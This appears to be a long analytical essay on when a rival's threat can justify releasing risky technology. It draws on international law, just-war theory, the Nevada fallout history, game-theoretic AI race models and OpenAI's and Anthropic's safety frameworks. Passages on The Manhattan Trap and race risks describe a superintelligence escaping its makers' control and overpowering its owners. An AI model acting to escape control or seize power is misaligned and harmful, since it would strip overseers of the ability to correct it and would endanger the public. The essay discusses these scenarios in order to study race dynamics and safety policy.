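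Hungary, however, was the cautious party, since it broke its promise in order to stop a project whose dangers were uncertain. The same strictness would apply to a country that broke a treaty to halt a dangerous AI project, so this strictness protects existing obligations rather than caution itself.

International lawyers are strict about the plea of necessity because it is easy to abuse. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* points out that a state can use it against countries that did nothing to cause the danger. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes a state that invokes the plea as breaking an obligation to a "less imperilled State". The Commission's example of abuse is Germany's occupation of Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914, which the German chancellor defended with the words "necessity knows no law".

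A neighbouring rule, Article 24, is closer to the problem of release risk. It excuses a pilot or captain who breaks the law to save lives, for example by entering foreign territory in a storm, but not if this is likely to create "a comparable or greater peril". The Commission's examples of such a peril are a military aircraft full of explosives making an emergency landing and a crippled nuclear submarine that might contaminate the port where it seeks refuge. Even if the crew are in real danger and have nowhere else to go, the rule does not excuse them for putting people on shore in that much danger.

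### Walzer's supreme emergency

The philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that an extreme threat can justify even the deliberate killing of civilians. Alex Bellamy's *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004) examines this argument. Walzer holds that civilians have a right not to be attacked, but he makes an exception for a *supreme emergency*, in which the danger is so close that there is no other way to fight and win, and so horrifying that defeat would mean something like mass slaughter. He thinks Nazi Germany posed such a danger to Britain in 1940, and that Britain was justified in bombing German cities until 1942. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had joined the war and Germany had begun to lose battles, so he thinks the bombing should have stopped.

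Bellamy makes four objections to Walzer. Walzer bases his theory on individual rights but lets a calculation override them. Allowing an exception weakens the rule against attacking civilians, which is perhaps the most important limit on war. Walzer also gets the history wrong, because in 1940 Britain had help from Australia, Canada and India and, as he partly concedes, had alternatives to bombing cities. Finally, attacking civilians is poor strategy, since armies win by concentrating on the enemy's forces.

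The historical objection shows that Britain in 1940 may not have met Walzer's conditions, but not that the conditions are wrong. The strategic objection would defeat the exception if there were always a better alternative, as Bellamy believes, but no one can guarantee that for every future war. Lund (2011) defends Walzer in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, arguing that the exception is narrow and fits the value Walzer places on political communities. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, considers whether an enemy could use the same exception. If the United States may impose grave risks because it fears Chinese domination, China may reason the same way about American domination. The law of war gives Walzer little support. According to the ICRC's *Necessity defence*, it allows a plea of necessity only where a rule explicitly provides for one,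 because the rules were already written for emergencies.

Someone who releases a risky technology does not usually intend to hurt anyone, so Walzer's rule for unintended harm is more relevant than his exception. The traditional doctrine of *double effect* permits an attack on a military target that will foreseeably kill civilians, provided that their deaths are not the aim and are not out of proportion to the military gain. Walzer thinks this is too easy to satisfy. He wants soldiers to show "a positive commitment to save civilian lives", even if that puts them in more danger. A company or government that releases a technology would likewise have to accept months of delay or lost sales, for example, to reduce the danger to bystanders.

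### Who created the emergency

Rita Floyd, who studies the ethics of security at the University of Birmingham, extends this kind of reasoning beyond war in *The Morality of Security* (2019). She asks when a government may treat a problem as a security threat and respond with measures that would normally be unacceptable. Her main conditions for starting are these:

- there is an objective threat to the survival or essential character of something, such as a political order or an ecosystem;
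- whatever is under threat deserves protection because it serves basic human needs;
- the government sincerely intends to protect it;
- the expected good is greater than the expected harm;
- emergency measures have a better chance of success than the alternatives.

The measures must then address only that threat, cause as little harm as possible, respect certain human rights and end once the threat has gone. If Germany had been the Manhattan Project's only justification, the project would have failed the last condition by continuing after Germany's defeat. Floyd's threat condition also requires the threat to be real, so a government that sincerely but mistakenly believed in the missile gap would not have met it.

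In *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner objects to the way people describe such emergencies when they defend research on geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by methods such as spraying sulphur particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Supporters of this research admit that geoengineering could be dangerous, but they argue that we should prepare it because a future generation might have to choose between it and a climate catastrophe, and it would be the lesser evil. Gardiner does not deny that it might be, but he argues that presenting the choice this way hides the fact that the emergency would arise because richer countries had failed to cut their emissions when they could. People who foresee that failure can still avoid it, and if they don't, they owe its victims much more than a risky technology.

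A man who sets fire to a street may be right to blow up a house to stop the flames, but the fire does not excuse him, and he should pay for the house. This treats responsibility better than Article 25's complete bar, which could leave innocent people unprotected because their government had behaved badly. If Budapest's water had been about to become undrinkable, its residents should not have had to drink it because Hungary had signed a bad treaty. Responsibility for the emergency should affect who pays and how far anyone trusts the same actor's judgement about the remedy more than it affects whether the remedy is allowed. The same applies to AI companies that help create the competition they then cite as a reason to hurry.

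### Refusing to act also imposes a risk

People who would die because a government withheld a vaccine have not consented to dying either. Bellamy acknowledges the force of this reply. He cites Augustine's view that failing to protect the innocent from grave injustice, when one can, is as much a crime as committing it. He also thinks that people rightly condemned the Dutch peacekeepers who failed to protect civilians from the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, in Bosnia. Similarly, a leader who let a country fall to avoid doing wrong himself would be putting his conscience above the people he was supposed to protect.

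The reply shows that a lack of consent cannot always require waiting, since sometimes nobody has consented to any of the options. Driving would also be impossible if every pedestrian had to agree first. But the reply is strongest for those who have a duty to protect the people in danger, as the peacekeepers did. A government has such a duty to its own citizens, but a company that wants to sell a model has no comparable duty to defend them from China.

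Refusing a release may also endanger different people than the release would. If an American release makes Americans safer from China but exposes Kenyans to more cyberattacks, an official cannot justify this to the Kenyans by saying that they too would have been at risk without the release. He would have to show that they gain enough from the protection to make up for the extra danger, or explain why they should bear that danger for someone else.

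### Nuclear tests in Nevada

The United States carried out its first peacetime nuclear tests on Pacific atolls, which required a fleet, thousands of people and months of preparation. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, had studied a site at home but decided against using one except in a national emergency. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began in June 1950. Officials wanted to develop weapons faster and feared that a wider war might cut off the Pacific sites. In December 1950 President Harry Truman approved testing on part of a bombing range northwest of Las Vegas. The government already owned the land, Los Alamos was close, and few people lived immediately downwind. The first bomb exploded there on 27 January 1951, and about 100 more atmospheric tests took place by 1962.

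Officials knew that fallout, the radioactive dust from an explosion, could drift beyond the range. At a meeting in Los Alamos in August 1950, scientists including Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller estimated the doses outside it. They recognised that some people might receive a little more radiation than doctors considered completely safe, and Fermi suggested precautions such as warning people to stay indoors. But in January 1951 the AEC put up handbills telling residents to expect no danger outside the range. In May 1953 a test called Harry sent heavy fallout over St George, a small town in Utah, and officials told residents to stay inside for a few hours. A 1957 booklet still advised residents not to worry if their Geiger counters were "going crazy".

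At first the AEC paid most attention to radiation from outside the body, but for many Americans the greater danger to the thyroid was in milk. Cows ate grass contaminated with iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid, and children drank the milk. The AEC gave film manufacturers better warnings than it gave parents. After fallout damaged Kodak's film, it agreed to tell manufacturers about tests in advance so that they could protect their materials.

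In 1983 Congress ordered a study of the iodine doses. The National Cancer Institute's study, published 14 years later, found that about 160 million people had received an average of roughly 2 rads to the thyroid (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Small children typically received several times the average. The Institute estimated that the fallout would cause about 49,000 lifetime cases of thyroid cancer, with a 95% range of 11,300 to 212,000. That is about one case per 3,300 people, with a range of one in 14,000 to one in 750. Most patients survive thyroid cancer. The estimate excludes leukaemia and other illnesses, as well as people in Canada and Mexico.

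The victims had little success in court. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent in 10 of 24 test cases, partly because it had not warned people properly. An appeals court overturned the decision in 1987 because federal law protects the government from lawsuits over many of its policy choices.

In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act and apologised to people who, it said, had been "involuntarily subjected to increased risk of injury and disease". The law offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties of Utah, Nevada and Arizona and later developed one of the listed cancers. It also covered uranium miners and participants in the nuclear tests. By the time Congress let the law lapse in June 2024, the government had approved more than 40,000 claims worth about $2.6 billion.

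In July 2025 Congress revived the programme, raised the payment for people downwind to $100,000 and extended it to all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, where the first atomic test took place in 1945. Of the five counties where the Cancer Institute had found the highest average iodine doses, four were in Idaho and one in Montana. The 1990 law covered none of them, and the 2025 law still leaves out Montana.

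### Which conditions the Nevada tests met

The threat was serious because a hostile Soviet Union had just acquired nuclear weapons and American soldiers were fighting its allies. It was less clearly imminent, because in 1950 the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union only a handful. The case for testing in Nevada was weaker after the fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953, but atmospheric tests continued there without a new public justification for the site.

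The expected benefits of nuclear testing may have outweighed the harm. If a nuclear war would have killed 50 million people, and the tests made one less likely by a tenth of a percentage point, they saved an expected 50,000 lives. The central estimate of thyroid cancers from the tests is about the same number, and most of those cancers were not fatal. But nobody knows whether the tests reduced the chance of war, and the officials who approved them had no estimate of how many cancers they would cause.

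The Nevada tests most clearly failed the requirement that there be no alternative. The United States kept using its Pacific sites throughout the 1950s, so it could have tested bombs there, though at greater cost. Moving every test to the Pacific would have shifted more of the danger to Marshall Islanders, who had even less say than people in Utah. Underground testing was another possibility, and the first fully contained underground test took place in Nevada in 1957.

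The government could also have carried out the same tests with much less harm. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so only about 3% is left after 40 days. Farmers could have fed their cows stored hay after a test, or dairies could have turned contaminated milk into powder or cheese and stored it for six weeks. Parents could have given their children powdered milk. Because none of these measures would have delayed the weapons, letting children drink the contaminated milk was unnecessary even if the tests were needed.

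The false reassurance was not necessary either. The AEC feared that frank warnings would cause alarm and endanger the programme. At a meeting in February 1955, Commissioner Thomas Murray said, "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests – nothing." But the film manufacturers received warnings, and the tests still went on. A government that hides a risk because people might object is no longer guessing what they would agree to, because it expects them to refuse.

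### Consent when other countries bear the risk

The people of Utah could at least vote, but people abroad who are exposed to a release have no vote, and their governments may first hear about the decision from the news. International law offers a starting point. Under the Commission's Article 20, a state's consent must be freely given and actually expressed, so another state cannot presume that it would have agreed if asked. One country's consent does not bind another, and it covers only what that country agreed to. A country that lets foreign airliners cross its territory has not agreed to let in aircraft carrying troops. Similarly, a country that lets its hospitals use an American model over the internet has not agreed to the release of that model's weights to everyone.

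If every government had to agree, though, any one of them could block a release, as the stubborn house owner could but on a much larger scale. A rival could refuse simply to gain time. Under Haggstrom's proposal to require the support of a solid majority of the world's population, no single government could block a release, but no institution exists that could ask everyone. For most releases, the realistic aim is a set of protections that gives affected people some of what consent would have given them.

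Disclosure is the least demanding requirement. A developer could tell other governments what tests had found, which harms it feared and who would probably suffer them. Patients who receive a medicine under an emergency authorisation are entitled to similar information. Disclosure need not help attackers, because a developer can describe a danger without explaining how to cause it. The AEC, for example, could have warned parents about milk without revealing how to build a bomb.

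Representation would give outsiders some influence before the decision. Affected countries could nominate experts to a review panel or choose some of the people who test a model. The panel would be a check only if it could delay a release or at least force a public explanation. Governments do not always represent the people most at risk, as the Nevada tests showed. They may also agree under pressure. A poor country would not have consented freely if it accepted a dangerous release to keep its access to American chips.

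Compensation also tests whether the advocates of a release believe their own figures. If its benefits exceed its expected harm, the people who gain can pay for the harm and still come out ahead. They should set up a compensation fund before the release, because victims who have to prove their case afterwards may wait for decades. Even in *Surocco v. Geary*, the judges wanted the legislature to provide compensation. In a later case about public construction work, the California Supreme Court treated it as settled that there are limits to how much damage a government can make a property owner bear without payment. But no fund can compensate anyone for human extinction, so for that risk the case for release has to rest on prevention and on the right to make the decision at all.

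An average may not show who most needs protection. The average American received about 2 rads from the Nevada tests, but a child who drank fresh milk in Meagher County, Montana, could have received many times more. An official who looked only at the national figure would have had no reason to send that child powdered milk. Before releasing a model that is good at finding software flaws, a company should likewise identify the people an attack would hurt most, such as patients in hospitals with old computer systems, and help repair those systems first. Many of these hospitals will be in countries that had no part in the decision to release the model.

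## What happens when each rival uses the argument

An American official who cites China as the reason to release a risky AI system gives Chinese officials a reason to release theirs, because a stronger American system makes the threat they feared look more real. If they speed up in response, the American official concludes that he was right to warn about them. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*, in which what one state does to protect itself makes another feel less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off.

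Unlike a disease, a rival can respond to a decision to deploy. When two rivals both use the break-even formula, each one's estimate of the threat depends on what the other decides, so each must predict the other's choice before using the formula. Game theory is the usual tool for this problem.

### The payoff table behind the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a game between two states, A and B. Each state can race to AGI or wait. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

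| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by waiting. Racing is therefore A's *dominant* choice, the better one whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited, a situation known as the *prisoner's dilemma*.

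Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong and revise them in three steps. The numbers only rank the outcomes and do not measure how good they are.

| Assumption | Both wait | Race alone | Wait while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A mutual race is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
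| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Their first step reflects how a race affects safety work. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. A test that reveals a danger is also of little use if stopping would put the developer too far behind its rivals. Even if alignment were solved, a state could still misuse a perfectly obedient AGI, or start a war to prevent its rival from getting one.

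But this step does not change the decision, because racing is still dominant. Both sides end up with 1 instead of 2. Proving that a race would be terrible for everyone does not by itself give either side a reason to stay out of it.

In the second step, the payoff for racing alone drops from 4 to 3, because coming first may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer dominant. That is true of strict dominance, but racing is still never worse than waiting, and it is better if there is any chance that the other side will race, so a careful government would still race.

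Their conclusion therefore depends on the last step, which raises the payoff for mutual waiting to 5 because the two states could cooperate on safety and lower the risk of war. Each state now does best by matching the other's choice, which game theorists call a *trust dilemma* or stag hunt. If A takes the numbers literally and thinks B will wait with probability p, waiting gives it 5p and racing gives it 3p + (1 − p), so waiting is better if p is above one third.

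If its rival waits, a state does best by waiting too whenever mutual waiting is better for it than racing alone. Cooperation can make mutual waiting the better outcome, but so can the danger that a state racing alone loses control of its AI. If that danger cut the payoff for racing alone to 2, waiting would be the best reply to waiting even if the payoff for mutual waiting stayed at 3. The required p would then be one half.

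If a mutual race is worse than letting the other side win, perhaps because it would probably end in extinction, each state wants to race only if the other does not, as in the game of chicken. A government can then gain by convincing its rival that it will race no matter what, but the result is disastrous if both try this.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

States and companies can also go a little faster by taking a little less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e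 = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it keeps its score just above the other team's. That lets it be safer than the other team by Δ. The trailing team could win by cutting its safety slightly further. It has no reason to do so if its own victory, worth s − Δ, would be no better for it than the leader's victory, worth s(1 − e). Setting the two equal gives the leader's level of safety:

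s = Δ / e.

If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader takes no risk at all.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster to 20%, and so does halving the enmity to 0.25. This result can be used to support either a larger American lead or better relations with China. However, both countries can work on reducing hostility, while only one can be ahead.

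More teams usually mean a smaller gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. With full enmity, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most of these programmes hardly affect the calculation, because the leader only has to worry about its closest competitor.

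*Racing to the precipice* finds that information can make the race more dangerous. The table shows the average chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5. When capability ranges only from 0 to 1, a team can make up for almost any lack of it by taking risks. When the range is 0 to 4, capability matters much more.

| Teams | Range of capability | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
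|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

A team has a reason to take more risk if it learns that it is weak, or that it is leading but a rival is close. Knowing every team's capability is not always more dangerous than knowing only one's own, because a team that sees it is clearly ahead has less reason to cut safety. But in all four rows, the teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own.

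Arms control depends on each side knowing what the other is doing, but in the model this information only helps the teams compete, because they have no way to agree to hold back. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting whether a country is keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how good its best system is.

### States that can wait and learn

Armstrong and his co-authors give each team a single choice, but a government can delay a release and learn how to make it safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states whose knowledge grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable system it can build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. Once it reaches the highest level of knowledge, it can deploy without risk. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the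 race reduces a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1, so both states consider a shared disaster worse than defeat.

Even then, they may not wait. Suppose two equally advanced states have an enmity of 0.3. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so each faces an expected harm of 0.15, on a scale where a disaster counts as 1. One of them could deploy a cautious version that has a 50% chance of settling the race at once, through either victory or disaster. That would halve its expected harm from losing, so it gains from deploying if the risk of disaster is below 7.5%. If the enmity were 0.1, it would deploy only if the risk were below 2.5%. Stafford and colleagues find that greater enmity never makes a disaster less likely.

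Safety research, on the other hand, sometimes makes a disaster more likely. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.3, one state is ahead of the other. If the most capable version each state can build has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. These are best cases, since Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous stable outcome. Engineers who reduced the risk from 21% to just under 17% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using systems they had previously held back. A much larger improvement would still help, and so would a small one if both states were already deploying their riskiest systems.

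Stafford and colleagues also find that a larger lead is not always safer. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can be careful. The danger is greatest when a hostile state is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning if it cuts corners. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model with known capabilities, by contrast, a longer lead always makes the leader at least as safe. The results differ because in Stafford and colleagues' model the trailing state can deploy its own weaker system and possibly win with it. It therefore matters for American policy whether China could gain a decisive advantage from a system that is not the best in the world. If it could, export controls that leave it behind but still able to compete may increase the danger.

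### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. The paper argues that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

If China's leaders believe that an American project will soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they have a reason to attack its data centres and chip factories first. They might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing either. The project might stay secret, but it would need too much construction and electricity to hide. Or China might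 think it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spies could keep the race close by stealing the American system.

An American project that survived all this could still escape its makers' control. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. It would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities jumped too fast for other states to respond, and that speed would also leave researchers little time to work out how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower Congress and the courts, which might destroy the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

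To show why a government might race anyway, Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad, so it chooses to build. But the example leaves out the danger of war. If the project also had a separate 15% chance of causing an equally disastrous war, its total risk would be 23.5% (1 − 0.90 × 0.85), and holding back would be better. Even without the risk of war, holding back would be better if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%.

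The paper concludes that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In its payoff table, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Taken literally, these numbers make cooperation worthwhile if the chance that the other side will comply is more than one in nine. The paper therefore argues that verification could work even if it were "far from perfect."

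The threshold is low because being left behind is only one unit worse than racing together. Yet Katzke and Futerman also say that governments regard being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case. If being left behind were worth −50, the other side's compliance would have to be at least 86% likely. They would reply that a mutual race is nearly as bad, because it could end in war or extinction. A government that puts the chance of those outcomes at a few per cent will not be persuaded, so the argument is most persuasive to people who already believe that superintelligence would be as powerful and as hard to control as its critics say.

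In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues identified three risks in an AI race: a rival may overtake the country that started it, the race may lead to war, and everyone may lose control of the technology. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, while the third means that the race may have no winner.

There are reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and neither country seems likely to attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. War could also start by mistake. Governments can count missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure AI, so each side might expect to win. A race could also leave less time for decisions in a crisis and tempt governments to let AI help decide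 whether to launch nuclear weapons.

Leaders' doubts weaken the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, because leaders who don't believe in superintelligence are unlikely to go to war over it or sign a treaty to prevent it.

### Deregulation on both sides

Governments can also race by removing rules. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He rejects the three claims that he argues must hold for it to make strategic sense: that the resulting lead will last, that regulation slows innovation significantly, and that the extra speed makes the country safer.

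To show that leads do not last, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages exaggerate how close China is, since it has still been about seven months behind on average. But seven months is short, and a government that repeals a safety rule to gain a few months may not restore it afterwards.

Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Those companies show that some firms benefit from strict rules, but not that a whole industry innovates faster under them. Alexander's estimate that modest AI safety rules would shorten America's lead by only a few days better supports Abiri's conclusion.

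Abiri's third objection is that deregulation harms security at home. He expects cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. If both countries remove their safeguards, each gives criminals and enemies better tools to use against the other.

The case for acting without a rival's agreement is strongest for rules that protect a country whatever the rival does. Requiring American companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences would make it harder for a terrorist to build a virus and would hardly slow American AI. The rule is worth having whether or not China has one, so there is no dilemma. A cap on the computing power used to train new models is different, because China could gain if only the United States adopted it. An official who cites China to oppose both rules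 overlooks this difference.

### If the rival races anyway

In every version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, a state's best reply to a rival that races is to race too. If China would go ahead regardless, American restraint would reduce only America's contribution to the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not settle that case, because they think a state can influence what its rival does. There is little public evidence that Beijing is racing for AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has been inconsistent, because it has loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

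A rival that cannot be influenced will not necessarily race. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to build better models, and those reasons would remain during an American pause. But competing over products is different from racing for a decisive advantage, and two states can compete on products while both hold back from the most dangerous systems.

A state could also threaten to stop a rival that races. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a system of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which each side would sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first secretly, then with open cyberattacks and, if necessary, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time, but they worry that better defences against hackers would leave missiles as the only credible threat. A government might then bomb a data centre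 because it wrongly believed that a forbidden system was inside. They leave open whether deterrence or a race would be more likely to end in nuclear war.

Another objection is that nobody could verify an agreement. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because openness conflicts with security. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn how to attack it. The conflict is worst for technologies that are spread throughout the economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike.

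By that test, an agreement on all AI would probably fail. Katzke and Futerman think one on superintelligence could work, because such a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a country could keep these centres apart from the computers that run its military systems. They concede that this would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting chips would therefore work only for a time.

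The last worry is that the other side will exploit restraint, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty had no inspections, but inspections alone may not be enough. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty would need little enforcement because no rational state would want to break it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply even to small violations, and they find few concrete proposals for how to do this. The case for their view gets stronger as racing alone becomes more tempting.

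How much a country can gain by secretly breaking a pause depends on how long it takes to get caught. Suppose America pauses with a seven-month lead, China secretly continues at its usual pace, and inspectors discover this after three months. If America can restart at once, it is still about four months ahead, but if discovery takes nine months, it is two months behind. A short pause is therefore a safer way for America to test China's intentions than a long one. Pausing first would be riskier for China because it has no lead.

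### The facts that decide between the models

Much of the disagreement is about whether the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. They face a prisoner's dilemma if a state can gain more by racing alone than by joining in mutual restraint, which is plausible if the makers of superintelligence can control it and use it to dominate others. If racing alone is likely to end in war or loss of control, both states do better under mutual restraint, and they face a trust dilemma. Better evidence about whether researchers can control very capable systems would therefore do more to settle the question than another measurement of the gap between American and Chinese models.

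In a trust dilemma, a state's choice still depends on how likely the other side is to hold back and how badly the state would suffer if it alone did so. Inspections that quickly catch violations make the other side more likely to hold back and limit the harm if it doesn't. A country can recover from being exploited if a few months' lead is not decisive, but if such a lead is decisive, each side needs to be almost certain that the other will hold back.

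On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

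The announcement is evidence against the claim that China will not discuss the subject. It is much weaker evidence about whether either country would accept limits, because talking commits a government to almost nothing, and a government that meant to race would also have good reason to talk. An incident channel could make an accidental war less likely, but it does not change what either side gains by racing. An agreement to let inspectors visit even one large data centre would be stronger evidence, since inspections could expose a government that planned to cheat. The channel will provide more evidence when one country has a serious accident with its own AI and has to decide whether to tell the other.

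## How companies and governments have written the argument into their rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that account for the possibility that competitors will be careless, and the US Department of War has made the preference for speed a standing instruction. Outsiders can hold an organisation to a written rule more easily than to a speech if the rule specifies what evidence would justify taking more risk.

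### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tests whether a model reaches either of two levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A model at the *High* level makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model at the *Critical* level creates a new kind of danger, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it requires such safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

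The exception is in section 4.3. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It sets itself four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the other company has done this.
2. It must judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
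3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support that claim.

The first condition is stricter than most versions of the threat argument, because the rival must already have acted. A forecast that China will soon release something dangerous would not be enough. The reasoning is also sound, though incomplete. If terrorists can already download a model that helps them make a weapon, OpenAI's refusal to help them prevents less harm than it used to.

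The second condition is vaguer, since OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase. Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1% to 5%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add another 0.3 percentage points. That addition looks minor next to 5%, but few people would have called it minor before the rival's release, when it would have raised the risk by almost a third.

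The fourth condition requires OpenAI's safeguards only to be more protective than the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 20%, OpenAI could drop to 30% and still meet it. Only the second condition would prevent that drop. The fourth does keep two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because once OpenAI is slightly more careful than its rival, the rival cannot claim that OpenAI lacks comparable safeguards. But the least careful developer still determines how far the others can lower their safeguards, and it doesn't need such a clause itself to do so.

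The open-weight Chinese model Kimi K3 shows how the clause might work. Its users can remove its safeguards, so OpenAI could easily claim to be more protective. But Kimi K3 may not reach the High level in cybersecurity, which requires a model to automate either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. In government tests, it completed one simulated attack in ten, on a network with no active defenders. Even if it qualified, OpenAI's best models are much better at hacking, so weakening their safeguards could add a great deal of danger beyond what Kimi K3 had already created.

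OpenAI can also take a rival's conduct into account without meeting the conditions of section 4.3. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards for each dangerous model are sufficient, and one of the four things it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise that reasoning to protect safety or intellectual property.

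OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Outside experts take part when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it. Section 4.3 does not require an outsider to confirm that the rival is less careful, although OpenAI has an interest in finding that it is.

The short version in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions only rivals that release a high-risk system, while the full text also covers rivals that develop one without releasing it. The difference matters because outsiders cannot easily check a claim about a secret model, whereas they can test a released one. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the company was planning a revision, which may change the wording.

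### What replaced Anthropic's promise to wait

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures would keep the risks below acceptable levels (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2, 2025). This central promise did not depend on what other companies did, although Anthropic had always warned that it might revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

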